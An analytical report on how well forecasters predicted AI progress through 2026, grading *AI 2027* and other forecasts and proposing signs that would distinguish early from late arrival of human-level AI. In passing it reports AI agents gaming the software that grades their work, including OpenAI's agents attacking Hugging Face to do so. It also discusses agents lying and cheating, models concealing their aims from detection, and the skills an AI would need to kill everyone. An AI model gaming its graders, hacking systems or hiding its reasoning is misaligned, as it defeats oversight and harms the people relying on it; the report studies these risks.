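Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey that asked people to predict AI's scores on several tests at the end of 2025, and finds errors in both directions. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. Respondents were also about right on a test of AI research tasks. They underestimated scores by 20 percentage points on a cybersecurity test and by 13 on a test of simple computer use, but overestimated them on SWE-bench Verified, where they expected 88% and the best model scored 81%.

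The blogger jessicata, who checks AI forecasts every year, found that most predictions about 2025 had overestimated progress. She warns that her sample isn't representative, because people who make striking near-term predictions tend to be those who expect AI to be impressive. Todd mostly scored groups who had answered set questions, many of them about 2026, and the average panel member had underestimated progress for that year. The two results are compatible because they cover different kinds of forecasters and different years.

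Marcus's record shows how much a forecaster's ranking depends on the question. He predicted that by the end of 2025 no AI system would manage more than four of a list of hard tasks, one of which was writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. jessicata judged him correct. At that point he would have ranked well above Elon Musk, but his forecasting on mathematics went badly a few months later.

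### What company leaders got wrong

Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18. Amodei's best-known prediction fits this fairly well. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. That period ended in September 2025, and jessicata's yearly review counts the prediction as false. But in 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its own software. Amodei may have meant the whole industry, though, and even a correct count of lines would be a poor measure of how much human work AI had replaced.

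Other predictions missed by more. Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, said in 2025 that AI would probably be able to do any screen-based job better, faster and more cheaply by 2026. The best AI system still completes under 16% of the real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to an acceptable standard.

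AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent predictions. Five had reached their deadlines by August, and only one of those had come true, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four that failed include Amodei's and Musk's predictions and Geoffrey Hinton's claim that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021.

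The fourth is Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. That verdict seems harsh because Anthropic's coding agent was earning over $500 million a year in annualized revenue by September 2025, so companies were using agents for work, even if few treated them as employees.

Anthropic's most important prediction is still open. In early 2025 the company expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, and its description closely matched the one in Amodei's essay. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6%. Today's models make it look unlikely, since METR doubts that even Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. If Todd's rule also held for longer predictions, something Anthropic expected in two years would take two to six, and so arrive between 2027 and 2031. He based the rule on much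 shorter predictions, though, so this is only a guess.

The superforecasters underestimated total AI revenue, but OpenAI seems to have been too optimistic about its own. Its revenue is $20 billion below its earlier projections, according to a TechCrunch report cited in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

### Grading *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and his co-authors included many numbers in *AI 2027*, partly so that they could check them later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress up to early 2026 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By July, a preliminary check gave about 75%.

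The pace is how far a measure has moved divided by how far AI 2027 predicted it would move by that date. When the scenario came out in April 2025, OpenAI was worth $300 billion. The scenario had leading AI companies reaching $500 billion that June, but OpenAI reached that value in October. The rise took about six months instead of two or three, a pace of roughly 40%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo then group the measures into categories and average the categories. Averaging the 15 predictions individually would give a higher figure (a mean of 75% and a median of 84%). They prefer the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which has grown mostly as expected. They are least sure how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power.

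The scenario overestimated some measures and underestimated others. It had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. METR's time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central forecast from the group's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph the group originally published, which contained an error. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario at first and much further ahead later. Todd notes that by September 2026 the scenario's leading company was earning $38 billion a year, while Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

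AI's contribution to AI research got the lowest score. The newsletter Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast, and pointed out that it was moving at only 17% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo replied that the group had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. He thought that help had since grown about as steeply as predicted, but from a lower starting point.

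Nine months later, the same measure was ahead of the scenario. Lifland and colleagues calculated in November, using METR's estimate for Anthropic, that AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. The real speed-up is unlikely to have changed quite that much, and part of the swing probably comes from how difficult it is to measure.

The overall pace is also uncertain. In August the AI Futures Project estimated it at 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. By then it had dropped the old predictions for test scores in mid-2025, including the slow one for SWE-bench Verified, so some of the apparent speed-up since February may come from the change in method. Its largest error was about public attention to AI. One author accepts in the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this measure may not belong in the average,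 because public attention doesn't make AI improve faster.

The story also had China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened. It put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in early 2026 the authors thought the real lead was two months at most.

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, starting 21 months after publication. If progress runs at 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the process starts in December 2027 and ends in mid-2029. At 75%, it starts in August 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred a range from mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future.

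### Dates that moved later and then earlier

Kokotajlo's forecasts go back further than most people's. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists them up to January 2026, and the group's later posts supply the rest:

| When he gave the forecast | Median | What he was forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Machines as intelligent as people |
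| November 2020 | 2030 | A "point of no return" |
| December 2022 | 2027 | AGI |
| April 2025 | 2028 | An intelligence explosion |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | The same |
| August 2026 | End of 2028 | Superhuman AI Researcher |
| November 2026 | 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher |

The 2018 date is a rough reconstruction, since he had given only a 30% chance by 2040. His median moved about three years further into the future between 2022 and January 2026, then moved closer again. His forecasts of 2030 and 2027, made ten months apart, are not directly comparable because they are for different milestones, and a Superhuman AI Researcher should arrive before AI that matches top experts at everything. Since August his group has also assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI development, which makes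 early dates more likely.

Around the start of 2026, several newspapers wrongly reported that Kokotajlo had pushed his forecast back from 2027 to 2030. They were comparing what had been his single most likely year, 2027, with his new median, 2030. His median had moved from 2028 to 2030. Scott Alexander had explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that AI 2027 was roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, but few people seem to have remembered this.

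Eli Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. He had started with a late date partly because he thought people who work on AI safety were biased towards early ones. By January 2026 his median had risen to 2035, after the AI Futures Project corrected its model and a study found that AI tools had slowed some experienced programmers down. In April 2026 the project moved its dates about a year and a half earlier, because new models had continued the fast trend in time horizons and Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. It moved them again in November in response to METR's report on Anthropic.

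Ege Erdil's median forecast in 2025 was about 2055, but he still gave about a 30% chance that AI would automate all remote work within ten years. According to Patel, Erdil's median has only ever moved earlier, and is now 2040 for full automation.

The Metaculus forecast is the easiest to compare over time, because its four conditions have stayed the same. It too moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Metaculus users were probably reacting to much the same news as Kokotajlo and Lifland, so the similar pattern isn't independent evidence that either move was right.

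### Does a good record carry over to 2035?

Forecasters who expected the fast trend to continue were right about mathematics, programming and revenue, while panels of experts expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters also underestimated progress in 2022 and again in 2025. If a group keeps underestimating AI, it makes sense to move its predicted dates earlier. Todd also correctly expected four sources of progress to keep working, which is better evidence that he understood the causes than a lucky guess at a score would be.

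However, the successes are less independent than they look. Todd's main mistake was to doubt that the faster trend would last. Someone who assumed it would last could have forecast FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and time horizons well from that one assumption. The assumption could still prove wrong before 2035 if computing power becomes too expensive or reinforcement learning stops producing gains.

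One wrong number can also ruin a long forecast. In a passage quoted by a reader under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Alexander looks back at a model of AI timelines that Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. She predicted spending on chips quite accurately, but assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency grows 3.7-fold at 30% a year and 243-fold at 200%. Her 30% estimate came largely from a paper about an older image-recognition task, on which researchers had already found the easy improvements.

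The AI Futures Project's scenario has held up unusually well, but in August the group gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by as much as METR's November report implies. Such a surprise within three months should make everyone less confident about the next nine years, though it doesn't mean the group is bad at forecasting.

Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Superforecasters who were badly wrong about mathematics were therefore right about the economy, which matters more to most people. This isn't evidence that human-level AI will arrive late, because most people who expect it early also expected no large economic effect by now. Todd, for example, wrote that most of the economy would "continue pretty much as normal for a while" in an essay arguing that AGI might well arrive by 2030.

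A reader of Second Thoughts describes *AI 2027* as two stories, one in which AI improves at a fairly steady pace until early 2027 and another in which it suddenly takes over most office work and then its own development. Nearly all the predictions Lifland and Kokotajlo have graded belong to the first story. Matthew Barnett predicted in 2025 that the scenario would look roughly correct until around 2029, but he didn't expect the American economy to grow by more than 15% in any year up to then. If he is right, *AI 2027* could keep scoring well for another two years and still be wrong about the second story.

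*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible. Of his eight major predictions, it rates three as on track and one, that freely available models would fade away, as clearly wrong. The other four can't be settled yet.

The past 18 months therefore give good reason to trust trend-followers over superforecasters on AI test scores in 2027 or 2028, but much weaker evidence about whether AI will be doing most people's jobs in 2035. Second Thoughts argued that the fast and slow views make nearly the same predictions until AI can do almost everything. Lifland disagreed, saying that plenty of evidence would appear before then, but that people might miss it if they waited for an obvious sign instead of looking carefully.

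## Which signs would tell the scenarios apart

Most news about AI fits every scenario. Kokotajlo and Erdil both expect the next model to beat the last one at mathematics, so neither has much reason to change his forecast when it does. An observation favours one scenario only if it is more likely in that scenario than in the others.

### How far one observation should move a forecast

Forecasters can measure the strength of a sign with a likelihood ratio. This is the chance of seeing the sign if a claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The rule for updating is:

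odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

According to Patel, Erdil sees around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, and Kokotajlo sees more than a 50% chance. If we treat Kokotajlo's figure as exactly 50%, the odds are 1 to 4 for Erdil and 1 to 1 for Kokotajlo. Suppose something happens in 2027 that is four times as likely if an explosion is coming as it is if one isn't. Erdil's odds become 4 to 4, or 50%, and Kokotajlo's become 4 to 1, or 80%. Erdil's estimate would then match Kokotajlo's current one, but the two would still be 30 points apart. After two more signs of the same strength, they would be at 94% and 98%.

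The ratio alone doesn't determine what they should think if the sign fails to appear. A sign with an 80% chance if an explosion is coming and a 20% chance otherwise has a ratio of four, but so does a sign with chances of 40% and 10%:

| What happens | Erdil, starting at 20% | Kokotajlo, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The sign appears | 50% | 80% |
| It doesn't appear, and the chances were 80% and 20% | 6% | 20% |
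| It doesn't appear, and the chances were 40% and 10% | 14% | 40% |

The best signs are therefore ones that almost always appear in one scenario and rarely in the other, because their absence is informative too.

Signs also have to be separate pieces of evidence. An improvement in AI's programming ability would raise its time horizon, its test scores and its share of the code written at AI companies. Someone who multiplied by four for each would be counting the same improvement three times.

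The strength of a sign can also depend on its date. In November 2026, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and Sayash Kapoor told reporters he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. The result shouldn't have surprised Kokotajlo much either, since he doesn't expect AI to take over all AI research until sometime in 2027. The same failure in December 2027 would be much stronger evidence against him.

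### Signs of an early or late arrival

Sarma and colleagues match each of their indicators to a point on which forecasters disagree. For example, the share of AI research done by AI is relevant to whether progress will speed itself up, and productivity figures are relevant to how quickly firms adopt AI. The researchers also name two events that should make people who expect human-level AI to arrive late reconsider: AI completing, without help, software projects that take several weeks, and AI doing more than half of AI research.

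The table below includes both, and other measures researchers have proposed. Erdil made the prediction about laundry-folding robots. The other values for 2028 and 2030 are rough inferences from each side's arguments, and neither side has endorsed them.

| Sign | Latest value | If human-level AI is a few years away | If it is 2040 or later | Who proposed the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at 50% success | 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | At least 3,300 hours by the end of 2028 | About 320 hours by the end of 2028 | Kinniment and colleagues |
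| Share of AI research that people lead | About three-quarters at Anthropic in August 2026 | Almost none by the end of 2028 | At least a tenth in 2028, including most choices of direction | Sarma and colleagues |
| Progress per unit of compute | Software becomes 3 to 10 times as efficient each year, depending on the estimate | The yearly gain is still growing in 2028, even without extra chips | The yearly gain is shrinking by 2028 | Cunningham and colleagues |
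| Learning on the job | Models struggle to learn from experience and rely on notes | By 2028, a model improves over months in a job as a new employee does | In 2030, people still have to repeat corrections | Patel |
| Robots doing household tasks | The best system reliably does 43% of the tasks Playground tracks, not all of them household tasks | By 2030, affordable robots do most chores in homes they have never seen | Robots fold laundry at human speed in 2027 but do only a few chores by 2030 | Erdil |
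| US productivity growth | 2.4% over the past year | Over 5% a year by 2030 | About 2% a year in 2030 | Sarma and colleagues |

The projected time horizons assume that the doubling time either stays at 3.6 months or returns to seven. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". But the graph covers software tasks, though people often take it to mean that AI will soon replace a large proportion of office workers. Someone could expect 3,300-hour horizons on software tasks in 2028 and still not expect human-level AI until 2040. A slowdown to seven-month doublings would be more informative than continued fast growth, because Kokotajlo's forecast would be hard to defend without continued fast progress in software.

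At Anthropic's recent pace, AI could soon be doing more than half of research, the threshold Sarma and colleagues use, but that would be weaker evidence than it sounds. The work left to people limits how fast research can go, so the two views differ most about the last tenth of research to be automated, which probably includes choosing what to work on.

Progress per unit of compute comes closest to measuring an intelligence explosion directly. It is also the hardest sign for outsiders to track, because they would have to separate the gains from better software from the gains from more chips, and companies keep both figures secret. Anthropic's safety policy, revised in July 2026, defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. The company wrote in its filing for a share sale that it "may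 imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra concluded from METR's report that it already had. Outsiders can't determine whether it has, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR relied on.

The best sign of whether AI can do ordinary work may be whether models can learn on the job. Vox reported that Patel saw no easy way to give them this ability. Kokotajlo argued on Patel's podcast that limitations such as data inefficiency would "melt away relatively quickly" once AI does all AI research. If AI has taken over the research by 2028 and models still can't learn a job, he will have been wrong that automating research quickly removes such limitations.

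Robots are less useful for telling the two sides apart than they seem. Erdil expects them to fold laundry at human speed in 2027, even though he forecasts human-level AI later than Kokotajlo does. If they do, that would support Erdil's forecast without weakening Kokotajlo's, which depends on software. The two views would differ more about how many chores a robot can do by 2030 and how much it costs.

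Productivity figures will take even longer to distinguish the scenarios, because people on both sides mostly expect ordinary growth until about 2028. The quarterly figures are also volatile, so a single quarter of growth above 5% would mean little. But two or three years above 5% would be very hard to explain if AI were only an assistant.

### A scenario that the evidence has already weakened

Signs can rule out some scenarios before 2028. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, lists the assumptions behind each of its scenarios, which makes the scenarios fairly easy to check. In the "Plateau" scenario of CFG's *The future of AI*, companies run out of good data, investors lose interest, and progress flattens by late 2026. But in November 2026, METR found that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which would be very unlikely if progress had flattened. AI could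 still plateau later, but it did not plateau by late 2026 as this scenario described.

The plateau scenario did correctly predict that AI agents would learn to trick the software that grades their work. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to do this. But a scenario in which AI escapes human control also predicts this behavior, so the attack doesn't favor the plateau scenario.

A second example is FrontierMath, which Sarma and colleagues listed in their early 2026 review of the field among the tests on which the best models remained well below expert level. They suggested that progress on such tests would show whether current methods can produce real reasoning or face a fundamental limit. By September, models had reached 94% on FrontierMath. That is strong evidence against a limit in mathematics, but much weaker evidence about work that can't be marked automatically.

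### Which questions are worth asking

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to systematically identify the most informative questions about AI's long-run danger. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each named events that would significantly change their estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They had to consider each event at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming that an earlier event had happened. The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds.

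The team ranked the questions by "value of information", which depends on how likely an event is and how much it would change the estimate of a risk. For example, if someone puts a risk at 10%, an event that would raise that estimate to 60% but has a 1% chance of happening contributes an expected rise of half a percentage point. An event that would raise it only to 20% but has a 40% chance of happening contributes four points, so it is more worth watching.

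They then compared 13 of these questions with ten popular ones from forecasting websites. The scores are percentages of the most that any question could tell the forecaster:

| Question | Origin | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Do AI systems take away many people's basic freedoms by 2030? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Does a developer have to disable an AI that seeks power by 2050? | Interviews | 1.59% |
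| Does an effort to align superintelligence succeed? | Forecasting websites | 0.28% |
| Does machine intelligence match human intelligence? | Forecasting websites | 0.14% |

An event would count under the second question if, for example, AI systems in one country kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or restricted the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months.

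Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The question about matching human intelligence scored very low, which suggests that the superforecasters saw timing as a poor guide to whether AI will end in disaster. But only eight people rated the questions, and they were already fairly sceptical of the danger. Specialists who worried more put greater weight on how capable AI becomes and whether researchers align it, while the superforecasters cared more about concrete harm. The two groups' views may therefore not converge even if they watch the same events.

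Other forecasters have started from a scenario and worked backwards. Foresight Institute worked with Metaculus on questions about key milestones in its Tool AI and d/acc futures. An earlier project by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute began with four scenarios set in 2030. Such questions help track whether a scenario is on course, but reaching a milestone is evidence for that scenario only if the milestone would be unlikely otherwise. For example, if batteries become cheap, neighbourhoods will probably buy them whether or not the world is heading towards d/acc.

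### Signs of a good or bad outcome

Researchers or organisations proposed five of the six signs below, and the sixth is an inference from the scenarios. The expected values are also rough inferences, except for mutual inspection of data centres, which comes from the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

| Sign | Now | On the way to a good 2035 | On the way to a bad 2035 | Who proposed the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
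| Serious incidents and the response | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI later paused some work twice | By 2028, companies report incidents within days and can't resume until outsiders approve the fix | By 2028, incidents are larger and each company still decides how to respond | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Alignment methods on more capable models | Researchers have tested them mostly on work people can check | By 2028, they keep working when researchers deliberately withhold the means to check, then reveal the answers | By 2028, models cheat as often but hide it better | McCaslin and colleagues |
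| Outside inspection of companies | By invitation, and companies can redact what inspectors publish | By 2028, inspectors have a legal right to examine unreleased models | In 2028, companies still choose their inspectors and what the public sees | Sarma and colleagues |
| Agreement between the US and China | No working limit on AI development | By 2030, each country inspects the other's data centres | In 2030, there is no agreement, or none that people can verify | AI Futures Project |
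| Spread of benefits | Workers' share of US output is 52.7%, a record low | By 2030, the share has stopped falling, or citizens own part of the AI industry | By 2030, the share is much lower and nothing has replaced the lost income | Inferred |
| Concentration of power | Several companies can build leading models | In 2030, several still can, and courts and parliaments can overrule them | By 2030, one company or government has a lead that nobody can check | CFG |

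The first row pairs incidents with the response to them because a bad incident can improve the outlook if it leads companies and governments to act. The highest-scoring question in McCaslin and colleagues' study also pairs the two. Their question about an AI that seeks power lists hacking as an example, so the attack on Hugging Face comes close to meeting it. But the attack would count only if the developer then tried to disable or destroy an AI that had cost more than $5 million, and it isn't clear that a two-week pause qualifies.

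Outside inspection is the easiest of the six signs to observe. It already happens on a small scale: METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in trial risk assessments. Its reviewers can also disagree with a company in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. But in the later assessment of Anthropic's research, the company could redact anything that wasn't already public, and said it did so to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence.

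Under that arrangement, outsiders can at least learn how much they are missing. A law giving inspectors access by 2028 would be a fairly strong sign of a good outcome, since companies have resisted mandatory audits and few governments would pass such a law without a deliberate effort. Even then, inspectors might find a problem that nobody acts on.

The signs about China and the spread of benefits are easy to misread, because both endings of *AI 2027* include a peace treaty and generous incomes, even the one in which AI kills almost everyone. A treaty is a good sign only if people can check, without relying on AI they don't trust, that both sides are keeping it. Its importance also depends on which good future someone has in mind, since Plan A requires an early agreement and Amodei's approach doesn't.

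### Popular signs that settle little

Several of the figures that people cite most often would look much the same in every scenario over the next year or two.

**AI's share of code.** Claude could be writing this large a share of Anthropic's new code whether or not AI is about to take over research. Kwa argues that such figures imply a large gain for researchers, but a reader replied that faster coding had let people test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

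Once most models score close to the maximum on a test, it can't separate one forecast from another. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gave an 85% chance that a leading model would score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026, as one of several predictions of continued rapid progress. People who expect human-level AI to arrive late could have expected the same, since the best model had already reached 81% by the end of 2025.

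**Revenue.** The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. When companies grow at different rates, their combined growth can accelerate even if neither speeds up. Suppose one company earns $90 and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $10 and grows tenfold. Their total grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. Fast revenue growth is good evidence against a crash, but much weaker evidence about whether human-level AI will arrive in 2029 or 2040.

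Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards* (Wray, 2026). Wider use and better reporting would both raise the count even if each system were becoming safer. The severity of the worst incidents, and how long companies take to notice them, would be more informative.

**Warnings from staff.** An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September 2026 over fears about AI safety (Perrigo, 2026, *The AI Tipping Point*). *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) reports that dozens of politicians called for new rules. Companies that employ thousands of people, many of whom worry about AI, will have such resignations whether or not disaster is near, so the politicians' later actions are a better sign of which scenario is unfolding.

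### Will the decisive evidence come in time?

Geoffrey Irving thinks that waiting for signs is dangerous. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), an essay for TIME, he puts the chance that superintelligent AI will kill everyone at about 50%. He chose this rough figure because several basic debates about AI are unresolved, and he expects them to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course. He thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, and that AI development should be paused now.

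According to the summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Irving thinks an AI would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking into computers and moving between them, persuading people to act for it, concealing its thoughts, and coordinating with other agents. Companies deliberately train models in very similar skills, so a model that has all four might look like a successful product until it used them together.

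Concealment makes the problem hard because a model that can hide its aims would look safe whether or not it was. Good behaviour would be almost as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one, so a thousand more observations of it would hardly help.

Tools for reading a model's internal workings could partly get around this problem. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using such tools to demonstrate misalignment but adds that "failure to do so tells us little". Suppose, for illustration, that a tool flags 40% of deceptive models and 2% of honest ones. Someone who starts out thinking a model is 50% likely to be deceptive should raise that to 95% if the tool flags it, but lower it only to 38% if the tool doesn't.

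So evidence of danger can arrive early, while evidence of safety mostly can't. The signs divide roughly like this:

| When people can see it | Signs |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | Time horizons, AI's share of research, learning on the job, incidents, and whether inspectors have legal access |
| Around 2030 | Productivity, cheap household robots, the spread of benefits, and whether an agreement with China works |
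| Possibly too late to act on | Whether alignment methods work on AI that people can't check or stop, and whether those in power will give it up |

People need to check even the early signs often. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year, so an annual study would describe models that were already far out of date. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several imperfect measures continuously instead of waiting for a single good measure.

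Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, is more hopeful than Irving about agreement. She accepts that science is slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, and scientists took about 80 years to reach a rough consensus. AI is changing too fast to wait that long. In a randomised trial by METR, early-2025 AI tools seemed to slow programmers down a little. When METR tried to study the tools of late 2025, the experiment broke down because participants left or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI.

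Cotra notes that people used to argue about whether companies would build AI agents, connect them to the internet and let them run unsupervised, and that companies now do all three. Researchers also have thousands of public examples of agents lying and cheating to study, far more than they had ten years ago. She thinks scientists have a chance of agreeing on enough to justify serious technical standards in time.

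Cotra wrote that in May, and events since then support both of them. The attack on Hugging Face gave researchers detailed evidence that most of them could accept, and within two months the heads of rival companies were calling for slower progress. But those agents revealed their reasoning in writing, and an AI that didn't would leave investigators with much less to agree on.

Irving's argument about late evidence is therefore strong on the outcome of AI but weaker on its timing, because we can find out whether AI can do most AI research or learn a job before superintelligence exists. Uncertainty alone also doesn't justify his call for an immediate pause. Sarma and colleagues warn that a small chance of catastrophe can be used to justify almost any precaution, and that unnecessary rules do harm that is hard to see, such as keeping people from pursuing inventions. That harm matters little if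 the chance of catastrophe is 50%, as Irving believes, but someone who puts it at 1% could accept everything he says about late evidence and still oppose a pause.

Sarma and colleagues suggest tying each decision to the relevant sign. Governments would tighten security when a model first shows a dangerous ability, before the company sells it, and expand help for workers when they see jobs disappear. They would need to prepare both measures early, since retraining and better unemployment insurance take years to set up. But Sarma and colleagues are wary of fixed triggers for action. AI has already passed professional exams and reached hundreds of millions of people, and no single milestone changed policy much.
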